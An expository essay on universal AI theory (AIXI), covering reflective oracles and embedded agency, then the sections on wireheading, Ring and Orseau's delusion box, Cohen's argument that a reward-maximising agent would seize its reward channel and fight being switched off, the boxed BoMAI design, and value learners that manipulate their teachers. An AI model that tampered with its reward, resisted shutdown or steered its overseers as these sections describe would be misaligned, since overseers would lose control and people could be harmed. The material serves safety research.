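Fallenstein and colleagues use matching pennies as an example. Two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match, while the second wins otherwise. If each player is a program that simulates the other, neither simulation ever finishes. Perfect prediction would not help either, because whichever player was about to lose would switch.

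Their solution is a different imaginary device, a reflective oracle. Any program can ask it whether some program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less, but may answer at random if the probability is exactly p. It is called reflective because the program being asked about may consult the same oracle.

Suppose a program asks an oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. An oracle that always answers yes is wrong because the program then always outputs 0, and one that always answers no is wrong because the program then always outputs 1. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the case where the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

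The oracle can also handle programs that stall. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. In the version that Leike and colleagues use, the oracle must answer yes for any p below 0.3 and no for any p above 0.5, and either answer is allowed in between. It might treat the probability of a 1 as 0.4, which divides the missing 0.2 equally between the two outputs. Another program can find this number to any precision by asking about different values of p. The oracle thus turns semimeasures into ordinary probabilities.

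An agent can also use the oracle to choose between actions. If one action is worth 0.7 and another 0.5, the agent describes a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.7 − 0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.6, and asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2. The oracle answers yes, so the agent takes the first action. If the two values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer either way, but the agent can take either action because they are equally good. This avoids the problem with ties that made AIXI's choices harder to compute.

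In matching pennies, the only consistent answers make each player show heads half the time. If the first player were more likely to show heads, the second would always show tails, and the first would then do better by showing tails. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents who choose in this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that produces it.

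### What the oracle makes possible

Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to build a version of AIXI whose hypotheses are all the programs that can consult one such oracle. The mixture of these hypotheses is also such a program, and so is at least one optimal policy for the mixture. The agent's hypotheses therefore include worlds that contain other agents exactly like it. This gives each agent a grain of truth about the others, meaning that it assigns their actual behavior a nonzero prior probability.

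They also proved that some reflective oracle is limit computable. A program can search for one by giving rough answers to the first k questions, running the programs in those questions for k steps, and checking for contradictions. If it finds none, it adds another question and makes the answers more precise. If every extension leads to a contradiction, it goes back and changes an earlier answer. Each stage has only finitely many possible rough answers, so each answer eventually settles, though nobody can tell when it has.

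A grain of truth is not enough for players to learn to play well if they don't know what game they are in. Leike and colleagues describe two players of matching pennies with dogmatic priors, which make each player believe that leaving a fixed policy would bring zero reward forever. The first player repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always shows heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds. The second could win every round by repeating tails, tails, heads, but it never tries because it expects to get nothing. If both players use Thompson sampling instead, then in any computable game the probability that each is playing almost as well as possible against the other approaches 1.

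In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), including two of the 2016 authors, say that the earlier paper did not correctly state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They supply a solution in which Bayesian players who know the game, and whose priors cover all strategies that can consult the oracle, eventually play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium, without added exploration.

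This appears to contradict a 2001 impossibility result by Dean Foster and Peyton Young. If someone adds a small random amount to each payoff in matching pennies, the two actions almost never have exactly the same value. A rational player then has no reason to randomise, and a player who doesn't randomise is predictable. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their set of games is countable, so it does not allow arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs. The oracle can also complete stalled programs in a way that makes the two actions exactly equal in value.

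A more serious limitation is that all the players must share one oracle. Suppose two drivers meet on an unmarked road. Both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. Different oracles can pick different equilibria, so drivers with different oracles might each confidently steer into the other's path. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see how assuming a shared oracle could be justified in general, though they speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture.

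### Agents that predict their own actions

An agent that models itself as part of the world also has to predict its own actions, which makes it harder to consider alternatives. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. An agent that is certain it will take the $5 assigns zero probability to taking the $10, so calculating the expected value of taking the $10 involves dividing zero by zero.

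An agent that reasons by proof can go wrong in a stranger way. Suppose it will take the $5 if it can prove the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". If it found a proof, it would take the $5 and get $5, so the first half would be true. The second half would also be true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true, and by a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, such a proof must exist. An agent that searches long enough will find it and take the $5 instead of the $10.

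*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies the most direct way to include AIXI's actions in its model. The agent it studies, joint AIXI, applies the universal prior to the whole sequence of actions and observations, as though one program had produced both. AIXI's actions are harder to compute than anything in its hypotheses, so it is not guaranteed to predict them. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst possible sequence of actions.

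In their test environment, each observation copies the action before it. Hutter's 2009 open question concerned a sequence of the same form, in which every second bit copies the one before it. Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showed in 2011 that universal induction can fail to learn this copying rule. Some sequences of actions therefore prevent joint AIXI from learning even this simple environment. Ordinary AIXI does learn it, because its hypotheses don't have to explain the actions.

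Rescaling the predictions to add up to 1, as Solomonoff preferred, repairs this failure in every deterministic computable environment. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether rescaling also works when the environment involves chance. They also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the harmful actions itself, so they have not shown that it fails in practice.

Reflective oracles avoid this problem because they allow the agent's hypotheses to include its own policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses them to build agents whose hypotheses each describe a whole universe, including the agent itself. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do.

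The difference shows when an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. If the agent thinks its copy will make the same choice with probability q, cooperating has an expected reward of 3q and defecting has one of 4 − 3q, so cooperating is better whenever q is above 2/3. Under classical game theory, the agent should defect, because its choice does not cause the copy's, and defecting earns it 1 more whatever the copy does. Philosophers still disagree about which kind of reasoning is rational. Meulemans and colleagues argue that an embedded agent should treat its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do.

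They also show that the universal prior encourages such reasoning. It gives more weight to a universe with two similar agents than to one with two unrelated agents, because a description of similar agents can reuse code and is therefore shorter. They prove that their agents converge to an equilibrium in which each agent acts nearly optimally given its beliefs, including those about how similar the other agents are to it.

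### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Reflective oracles enlarge the set of hypotheses until it includes the agent's world. Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism instead allows hypotheses that describe only part of a world. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy links embedded agency to the failure of realizability and says the classical picture of an agent consists of an input channel and an output channel, with no physical world.

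An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent assigns no probabilities within the set. One hypothesis might be that every even-numbered bit copies the bit before it, while the other bits could be anything. The agent chooses the policy with the best expected result in the worst case that its hypotheses allow. If it can bet on individual bits, it will bet only on the even-numbered ones. The true world only has to belong to one of the sets, so the agent can learn the copying rule without a model of everything else. The drawback is that the agent may pass up a good opportunity when its hypotheses don't rule out a bad result.

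Kosoy and Alexander Appel extended this to infra-Bayesian physicalism in late 2021, and AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) discusses it as an approach to naturalized induction. The theory's hypotheses describe a physical universe from the outside, together with the outputs of programs. A mathematical rule determines which programs the universe is running. The agent knows its own program and can ask whether the universe runs it, so it can treat an anvil destroying its computer as an event after which the program no longer runs. The agent's utility function depends on which programs run and what they output. But in the original version, the agent can never prefer that a program not run, which makes it hard to express some ordinary human values, such as wanting to prevent suffering.

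### When the world contains people

A grower's behaviour is presumably computable, so AIXI's hypotheses include accurate models of a greenhouse and its grower, as long as the grower responds only to what AIXI does. But people also respond to how a machine works. A grower might read the machine's logs and act on what they show about its plans. This grower, like the thermometer in Soares's game, reacts to the machine's calculations, so an accurate model would have to repeat them. No program can repeat AIXI's calculations, and repeating those of a learner with limited computing power could take far longer than the learner allows for any one hypothesis.

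The grower and the machine also try to predict each other. A grower who knows that the machine learns by watching might open a window just to teach it something, and the machine would misread this if it assumed the grower was only hot. Wyeth and colleagues note that people must eventually stop such reasoning because their computing power is limited, and that a reflective oracle is one possible model of where it stops. They expect their convergence results to still hold if the other agents don't use the oracle, provided that the learning agent's hypotheses still cover those agents' behaviour.

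Self-prediction could introduce a different error. A prior that favours worlds with agents like the machine helps when the machine meets its own copies, but it might also lead the machine to expect the grower to choose as the machine would. The machine would then need evidence to correct that expectation before it could learn what the grower wants.

Some of the grower's wishes may be about the machine itself, such as that it stop running at night or accept a corrected program. AIXI could learn to predict what the grower says and does about these things. But the grower is asking for a change in how AIXI chooses, and none of AIXI's hypotheses describes a world in which that has changed.

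## What goes wrong when a universal learner is told to maximise reward?

AIXI could learn to predict everything a grower says and does, but it would use those predictions only to get more reward. Suppose the grower inspects the tomatoes each evening and types a score from 0 to 1, which the agent receives as its reward. The grower hopes the agent will earn high scores by growing healthy plants, but AIXI maximises the number it receives, so taking over the keyboard and typing a 1 gives it as much reward as a perfect crop would. Researchers call this wireheading, a word that recalls experiments in the 1950s in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through electrodes.

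### Why better prediction makes the problem worse

An agent with a poor model might connect reward only with watering and ripe fruit, and so look after the plants. But AIXI's hypotheses include every computable account of where reward comes from. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) point out in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* that these include the hypothesis that reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. This hypothesis is true, so AIXI will probably come to believe it. If some plan would then give AIXI lasting control of the key, AIXI would find that plan and carry it out.

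The grower would presumably unplug an agent that typed its own scores, so the plan would have to prevent that. AIXI can expect more reward over a long future if nobody can interfere. This gives it a reason to gain power over people, even though nobody rewards it for having power.

Leaving out an explicit environment model may not help. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows that any agent that can generalise to multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. Better performance or more complex goals require a more accurate model. The result doesn't imply that every such model covers the keyboard, but an agent that runs a greenhouse well would probably need to know how its own equipment works.

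### The delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau studied this problem in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* using an imaginary device called a delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's sensors. In each cycle, the agent sends an ordinary action to the world and a short program to the box. The box runs the program on the true observation and passes the result to the agent. At first the box passes everything on unchanged, and the agent has to discover that the box can alter observations. According to the entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

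Ring and Orseau compare four agents that maximise different things. The reinforcement-learning agent, which maximises reward as AIXI does, programs the box to report a reward of 1 in every cycle. Because the agent may be unsure that the box exists, they compare the worst case for using it (a reward of 1 if it exists and 0 if it does not) with the best case for leaving it alone (an average reward of r from honest work if it exists and 1 if it does not). The agent will use the box by the time it assigns a probability above 1/(2 − r) to the box existing. This threshold is 2/3 when r is 0.5, and about 0.91 when r is 0.9.

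The goal-seeking agent is rewarded once, when its observations match some goal, and each cycle of delay halves the reward. Suppose three observations would satisfy the goal, but producing them without the box takes ten actions. The agent then uses the box as soon as the box's probability exceeds 1/128. The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it predicts its next observation correctly, so it makes the box output something simple, such as endless zeros. Both agents stop observing the real world, whereas the reinforcement-learning agent can falsify its reward and leave the rest of its observation intact.

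Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box, because it can learn little from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for general AI. But it has no reason to want healthy tomatoes, and might kill them to see what happens.

They then let the environment change the agent's code. In a simplified case, the environment can replace the reinforcement-learning agent with a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets its own reward to 0. While its code is intact, the original agent can give itself a reward of 1 in every cycle. If it knows its environment, it behaves exactly like an agent that aims only to keep its code unchanged, so the tomatoes matter to it only if they affect its survival.

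In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard responds by defining utility on the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. This works only if the designers can identify what represents the plants in that model.

### Two explanations of the same reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne, 2022) extends the argument to advanced agents in general. Cohen explains it in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* by imagining a magic box whose display correctly shows how good the world is, from 0 to 1, which sets aside the difficulty of judging outcomes. A camera films the display, a program reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward.

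The agent can explain its past rewards with two models. In the box model, reward equals the number on the display, while in the camera model it equals the number the camera records. Cohen calls these the distal and proximal models. If nothing has ever come between the display and the camera, both models fit every past reward, and more observations of the same kind can't show which is correct.

The agent can test which model is right by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The hardware ensures that the reward will follow the number on the paper, which shows that the box model is wrong.

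Whether the experiment is worth running depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose honest work yields a reward of 0.8 per cycle, controlling the camera would yield 1 if the camera model is true, and the agent gives that model a probability of 1/100. The expected gain from the experiment is then about 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.002, per remaining cycle. If the experiment loses at most one cycle's reward, it is worth running when more than about 500 cycles remain. An agent that maximises only its next five rewards would not run it.

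Once the agent has settled on the camera model, its best long-term plan is to control what the camera sees for as long as possible. Cohen argues that the agent would never have enough security, since it would still benefit from a comet defence that cut the chance of losing the reward from one in a million to one in ten million. People want some of the same energy to grow food, and they would try to switch the agent off. The paper concludes that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably win this contest, with catastrophic results.

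### Which premises can a critic deny?

Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* sets out six assumptions and considers how each might fail.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do. | A system might earn high reward without considering where reward comes from. |
| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally. | A very pessimistic agent, or one that stays close to human behaviour, might never run the test. |
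| Its prior does not strongly favour the intended explanation of reward. | An agent that has seen only chessboards may never consider the computer behind them. |
| Testing the explanations is cheap. | A short-sighted agent has little time to benefit, and an agent that no longer learns cannot test anything. |
| With enough possible actions, the agent can probably secure its reward, unless theory rules this out. | Its designers might confine it physically. |
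| It can beat less capable opponents if winning is possible. | AI systems might never become that capable. |

For AIXI, the third assumption is about program length. "The world is a chessboard, and winning brings reward" is far shorter than a description of the Earth with a computer that simulates chess and stores the result in a memory cell. An agent that has only played chess may therefore give the longer explanation negligible weight. But an agent in a greenhouse already needs to model cameras and computers, so the camera model may take only a few extra bits.

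Designers could try to teach the agent which explanation they intend by covering the camera themselves during training and pressing a button to signal that the resulting number is not a true reward. Cohen replies that the agent could learn that reward is whatever number the camera reads unless someone presses the button. Each such trick makes the camera model longer without ruling it out. He thinks it's worth investigating whether enough such tricks could make the agent disregard that model.

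Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, ask more generally when an agent has a reason to tamper with its reward. In one of their designs, the agent judges future outcomes by its current reward function, so it would gain nothing by changing the function later. Cohen objects in his essay that the agent could still feed false observations into the function, and that Everitt and colleagues' remedy for this requires a known environment. A universal learner, however, is meant for environments that nobody has described in advance.

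Cohen also gives deliberately optimistic odds that the assumptions will fail. He gives a 40% chance that the assumption about rational learning fails for at least 40% of very advanced agents whose developers are not trying to avoid the problem. He gives only a 10% chance that every such agent violates at least one assumption. These are personal judgements, but they show why a few safe designs would not reassure him if other developers were free to build something else.

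### Does training with reward produce an agent that seeks it?

AIXI seeks reward by definition, but a trained neural network may not. The safety researcher Alex Turner argues that reward is not the goal of the systems it trains. Reward determines how training changes the system. The interviewers on Hear This Idea compare this with breeding from whichever dog in a litter does best at a task. The puppies may do the task well without knowing that anyone was selecting for it. On this view, a system trained with reward for good tomatoes might care about tomatoes, or about something else that coincided with high reward in training.

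Cohen agrees that a chess program can earn high reward just by trying to win. His counterexample is an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must use the score to work out what counts as success, test its guesses and then pursue whatever raises the score. An agent that learned to do this in games could do it elsewhere.

Turner's side also points out that people learn partly from reward signals in the brain, yet most don't devote their lives to producing those signals. Cohen answers that people also have innate drives, so their behaviour is poor evidence about a system that gets all its goals from reward.

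The video-game example shows that a very capable agent must be able to find out what produces a score, but not that it will want the score for its own sake. Someone can predict that a drug would feel wonderful and refuse it because it would change what they care about. Cohen's conclusion follows only if training also makes the pursuit of reward override any other goals the system acquires.

Wyeth, whose research group AIXI Labs studies AI safety through variants of AIXI, thinks this is fairly likely. Developers want systems that work on longer tasks and keep learning, and such systems would receive many reward-based updates during a single task. Training would favour pursuing reward across many kinds of task, and a system that generalises well should keep pursuing it in new ones. But he thinks a system might instead prefer something that merely accompanied reward in training, or stop caring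 about reward when it reflects on its own situation. In either case, its new goal could be just as harmful.

A critic of AIXI Labs raised a different objection in July 2026. People use reward to signal what they want, whereas in AIXI's formula reward is the whole problem, so it is unsurprising that AIXI ignores what the reward was meant to convey. People also know that their senses can mislead them, and they still learn what others want. The critic adds that developers now combine training on human text with short reinforcement-learning tasks and a fairly secure reward channel, because this conveys their wishes reasonably well. They would presumably move to longer tasks only if the reward still conveyed those wishes.

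This seems a good reason not to treat AIXI as a forecast of every advanced system. But it doesn't remove the danger from agents that do plan far ahead for reward, and Wyeth expects commercial pressure to favour longer tasks and continual learning. He also accepts that a more rigorous argument is needed to show that such agents will come to resemble AIXI. It is uncertain whether developers would notice the signal failing before an agent could exploit it.

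### A short-sighted agent in a closed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) presents BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), a universal agent that has no use for power in the outside world. Its computer is in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads the agent's text on a screen and types replies and rewards. The agent learns from its whole history but chooses actions only to maximise reward in the current episode, which has a fixed maximum length. If the operator asks to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and all its remaining rewards are 0. Anything the agent causes outside therefore happens too late to increase that episode's reward.

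At the start of each episode, BoMAI picks its most probable environment model and plans with it. Like the Mentee agent, it sometimes lets a human mentor act for a whole episode, and it is similarly guaranteed to eventually do at least about as well as the mentor. The proof assumes that both the environment and the mentor's behaviour are realizable.

The room alone does not make BoMAI safe, because the agent must also believe that outside events cannot affect its reward. The number the operator types is stored in a memory cell. BoMAI might suppose that its reward is whatever the cell contains, and trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later alters the cell. As with the box and the camera, if nobody has ever tampered with the cell, past rewards fit both this explanation and the one in which the reward is the number typed.

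Cohen and colleagues address this in the prior by multiplying each model's weight by β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1 and ℓ is the number of memory cells the model can use during an episode. Between episodes, its memory is unlimited. A model can therefore use fewer cells during an episode by tracking only the room, then working out afterwards what happened elsewhere. With β = 1/2, needing 20 more cells reduces a model's starting weight by a factor of about a million.

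In the analysis of BoMAI, a model is benign if the rewards it predicts for an episode do not depend on outside events that the agent causes during that episode. The safety theorem states that, as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1. The proof compares a perfectly accurate model with all the models that need more memory. If the accurate model starts with over 1,000 times their combined weight, the probability that they overtake it infinitely often is below 1/1,000.

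The theorem also assumes that every sufficiently accurate model that is not benign uses more memory than the true model. This is plausible, since tracking the room and the world outside should take more memory than tracking the room alone, but nobody has proved it. Cohen and colleagues looked at programs that scored above the median on a public leaderboard for reinforcement learning, and found that the programs for larger environments used more memory. That supports the general idea but doesn't test the assumption. The guarantee also requires a room that leaks no information and a computer that nobody has tampered with.

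The theorem gives no time by which BoMAI becomes safe. In the conference version of the paper, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) offer only an informal argument about the period before then. They expect the agent to learn that opening the door ends its reward, and to learn this long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

BoMAI can still mislead the operator, because it earns reward for a convincing answer, which may be wrong. Cohen and colleagues think people can correct this fault by trial and error, for instance by asking in the next episode for the best argument against the answer. The agent might also threaten to cause damage outside the room unless it gets a high reward. They think the operator could defeat such a threat by doing nothing after leaving the room, because the agent can act outside only through the operator.

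BoMAI could advise a grower about tomatoes, but the grower would have to score the advice before seeing the crop. *MONA* (2025) explores a related approach for trained agents, combining short-sighted optimisation with approval from an overseer who looks further ahead. One of its test environments is a small grid in which an agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then push in all the boxes. With two boxes, this earns 2 instead of 1, minus a small penalty for each step. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, and their own scoring gives this strategy 0. The overseer's approval in this test comes from a policy that is optimal under the designers' scoring, which they could compute because the grid is only 4×4. Nobody can yet write down the equivalent scoring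 for a greenhouse.

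## Can the agent learn its utility function instead of being given one?

A grower who can't write down a scoring rule for a greenhouse might still be able to teach the agent one. The agent would start out uncertain about its utility function and treat its observations as evidence about it. Dewey (2011) formally defined this idea in *Learning what to value*. Later researchers have asked where the evidence would come from and how to stop the agent from seeking out evidence that suits it.

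### Dewey's two agents

Dewey begins by replacing AIXI's reward with a utility function U that the designer writes. The resulting agent, an observation-utility maximiser, scores complete histories, which run from its first action to its last observation. It chooses

a = argmax_a Σ_h P(h | past, a) × U(h).

The sum covers every complete history h that could follow, and P(h | past, a) is the probability of h given the history so far and the next action a. Typing a 1 on the grower's keyboard no longer helps this agent, unless U gives high scores to histories that include this. But U still depends only on actions and observations, so a photograph of healthy plants could produce a high score.

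The designer of this agent also has to know what to write. Dewey's value learner needs only a pool of candidate utility functions, together with a probability P(U | h) that each one is correct given the complete history h. It chooses

a = argmax_a Σ_h P(h | past, a) × Σ_U P(U | h) × U(h).

Suppose the grower wants either a heavy crop, which needs generous watering, or sweet fruit, which needs sparing watering. The utility function Crop gives 1 for generous watering and 0 for sparing, and Sweetness gives the reverse. The agent currently gives Crop a probability of 0.6. It can water generously at once, or ask the grower first and water accordingly. Asking reduces utility by 0.1 under either function.

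| Action | History | Probability of history | P(Crop given history) | Crop score | Sweetness score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water now | Generous watering | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Ask first | "Heavy crop", then generous watering | 0.6 | 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.54 |
| Ask first | "Sweet fruit", then sparing watering | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.36 |

Asking is worth 0.9 and watering now is worth 0.6, so the agent asks, although nobody rewards it for asking.

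The agent's decision to ask first depends on the rule using the probabilities the agent will have at the end of each history. With its present probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the agent would value the two histories that begin with a question at 0.5 and 0.3. Asking would then be worth only 0.42, so the agent would water at once. The essay *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates this with a drone delivering a sandwich to a customer who is either at home or at work. If the drone uses its present probability of 50% for each place, it sees no benefit in finding out where the customer is.

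The essay also points out that a value learner is an observation-utility maximiser. The inner sum, Σ_U P(U | h) × U(h), depends only on h, so it is a utility function on histories. In the watering example, this function gives 0.6 for watering at once and 0.9 for either history that includes a question. Dewey's uncertainty is therefore a convenient way to write one fixed function, and whether that function is good depends heavily on P(U | h).

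### The missing rule of evidence

Dewey's agent needs a rule for P(U | h), but Dewey does not supply one. The watering example assumed that the grower's words settle which utility function is correct. Mathematically, the decision rule would work just as well if the agent used the colour of the watering can as evidence instead.

Universal induction's ability to learn any computable pattern does not ensure that it can find the right rule. It learns by giving more weight to hypotheses that predicted the observations well. AIXI can learn about rewards this way because it observes them, but a value learner never observes utility, and a utility function on its own does not predict anything.

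Suppose we pair the same environment model with Crop and with Sweetness. Each observation has the same probability under both pairs, so their relative weights never change. If the program for Crop is three bits shorter, Crop starts out eight times as probable as Sweetness, and remains so even after the grower has said "I want sweet fruit" a thousand times. The agent may predict that sentence perfectly, but no observation is labeled as evidence about utility.

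Choosing the utility function that is simplest given the history would not help either. A function that gives every history the same score has a very short program, and so does one that scores histories by the brightness of the camera image.

Someone has to connect the world to the values. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, write the connection in a form that shows what is missing:

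P(U | h) = Σ_ν P(U | ν) × P(ν | h).

Here ν is an environment model. Universal induction supplies P(ν | h), the probability of each model given the history h. The designer has to supply P(U | ν), the probability that U is the correct utility function if the world is as ν describes.

Everitt and colleagues reach the same conclusion about agents that learn an intended reward function from data their users provide. The agent never observes the intended rewards, so it can't learn from data how the users' behaviour relates to them, and the designer must specify that relation. If the designer gets it wrong, the mistake can be hard to fix, because the agent may judge a genuine correction uninformative and ignore it. A common proposal is to assume that people act more or less rationally to get what they want, but this raises other difficulties.

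### An agent that avoids its teachers

A poor rule of evidence can also give the agent a reason to interfere with its own learning. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent evenly split between two moral views, one that baking cakes is good and another that causing deaths is good. The agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can also ask which view is correct, and it has already worked out that the answer will be "cake".

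If the agent asks, it will value only cake, bake one, and get a utility of 1. If it doesn't ask, its probabilities stay at one half each, so three deaths are worth 1.5. It therefore causes three deaths without asking. If it could have made three cakes but caused only one death, it would even have given up some utility to learn the answer. Armstrong calls this motivated value selection. An agent that knows people well could do it subtly, by asking them questions when they are tired or by choosing examples that lead them to the answer it prefers.

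This agent already judges histories by its future probabilities, so it is not making the drone's mistake. Its fault is that it knows what it would come to believe if it asked, but does not believe it now. A Bayesian can't have beliefs like that about ordinary facts, because today's probability always equals the expected value of tomorrow's. Armstrong requires the same of beliefs about values. For every utility function U and every action a,

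E[P(U) after a] = P(U) now.

Armstrong calls this condition conservation of expected ethics. An agent that meets the condition and expects to hear "cake" must already be certain of cake, so it would gain nothing by not asking. It can still learn from a question whose answer it doesn't know. In the watering example, the grower's reply moves the probability of Crop to 1 or 0, but its expected value over the two replies is still 0.6.

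Armstrong noticed that the condition doesn't rule out every kind of manipulation, and the 2020 paper gives an example. A coin toss decides whether an agent will play chess as White or as Black, and its goal is to make its own side win. Before the toss, the agent can change its goal to making its own side lose. Either way, the probability that its goal will be a win for White is one half, so the condition holds. But the agent prefers to change its goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

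To fix this, Armstrong requires the condition to hold given any fact. Suppose the coin will land heads and the agent will play White. The swap then changes the probability that the agent's goal is a win for White from 1 to 0, which violates the stronger condition.

Armstrong did not know how to build an agent that meets this condition, and suspected that it might be too strong to be useful. The 2015 paper therefore also describes an agent that is indifferent to changes in its values. When its utility function changes from u to v, it receives a constant that offsets any difference in expected utility, so it has no reason to resist the change or to bring it about. As a result, the agent would sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now, and it has no particular reason to look after the mechanism by which people update its values.

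### Treating values as facts about the world

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if it has the form Σ_ν P(U | ν) × P(ν | h), where U is a utility function, ν is an environment model and h is the agent's history. The agent's actions affect what it finds out about the world but not which environment model is true, so if the correct utility function depends only on the model, the agent can't expect to shift its beliefs about values in a direction it likes. A process is riggable if the agent can shift the process's expected result.

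In their main example, a child will take up whichever career, banker or doctor, is recommended by the first parent they ask. If the child is sure that the parents agree but doesn't know which career they favor, the child learns a fact by asking either one. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", choosing whom to ask amounts to choosing the career.

The researchers tested a version of this in a small grid, where an agent could collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. In one test, both parents would have said "doctor". The agent with the riggable process avoided them, so its goal remained an even mixture of the two careers, and it took the money. This earned 4.9 under the mixed goal but −0.1 under the correct reward function. In another test, the mother was certain to say "banker".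 The agent went to hear her answer first and ended with 9.5, although it would have had 9.9 if it had gone straight to the money.

A second agent did well in both tests. It treated the career the mother would recommend if asked as the correct one, and it knew what she would say, so it didn't need to ask. The same method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designer chooses a default policy, and the correct utility function is whatever the process would have produced if the agent had followed that policy. For example, the designer could tell an agent to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope an hour from now if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can put its own message in the envelope, but it learns nothing from this about what would otherwise have been there.

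This method suits a universal learner in one respect, because its environment models already give the probability of observations for any sequence of actions, including the default ones. But AIXI's beliefs about actions it never takes, including the default ones, could stay wrong indefinitely.

The method has other drawbacks. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers must settle much in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". Everitt and colleagues add that the agent may ignore an actual correction if nobody would have made it under the default policy. The method also doesn't rule out learning by objectionable means, such as interrogating the user by force.

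*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) raises a more basic difficulty. When people's preferences change, it's unclear which ones the agent should serve, even if it isn't manipulating anyone. For example, a grower who tastes the first sweet tomatoes may stop caring about the size of the crop. Most earlier work tried to remove every incentive to influence people's preferences, but some changes may be legitimate.

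### Reward as evidence about utility

An agent could still use the grower's evening scores without treating them as its goal. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) propose an agent that uses reward as evidence about the true utility function.

In their model, the agent takes a single action a, which leads to a state s of the world. The state includes the condition of the agent's own sensors. A judge who knows the true utility function responds to s with the reward u(s), and the agent sees a reward r, which differs from u(s) if it has tampered with the signal. The agent has two sets of beliefs. B(r | s) is the probability that it will see reward r in state s, whatever the reason. C(u) is the probability that u is the true utility function, and C(r | s) is the total probability of the functions that give s a score of r. After seeing r, the agent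 rules out every function that gives s a different score. The value of an action is

V(a) = Σ_{s,r,u} B(s | a) × B(r | s) × C(u | s, r) × u(s).

With this change alone, the agent will still control the reward signal just as AIXI would. Every remaining function gives s a score of exactly r, so V(a) equals the expected reward.

In Everitt and Hutter's chess example, the agent believes with probability 2/3 that losing is bad (utility −1) and with probability 1/3 that losing is good (utility 1). Keeping the position neutral is worth 0 either way. The agent can lose on purpose and rig its sensor to report a reward of 1. It assumes that a reward of 1 after a loss is possible only if losing is good, so it becomes certain that the judge wanted it to lose, and it values this plan at 1.

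Their solution is to let the agent take an action only if B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r and every state s that might result. After a loss, if the sensor is working, B and C both assign a probability of 1/3 to a reward of 1. If the agent has rigged the sensor to always report 1, B assigns that reward a probability of 1 while C still assigns it 1/3, so the constraint rules out rigging the sensor.

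For every action that remains, Everitt and Hutter prove that

V(a) = Σ_{s,u} B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s).

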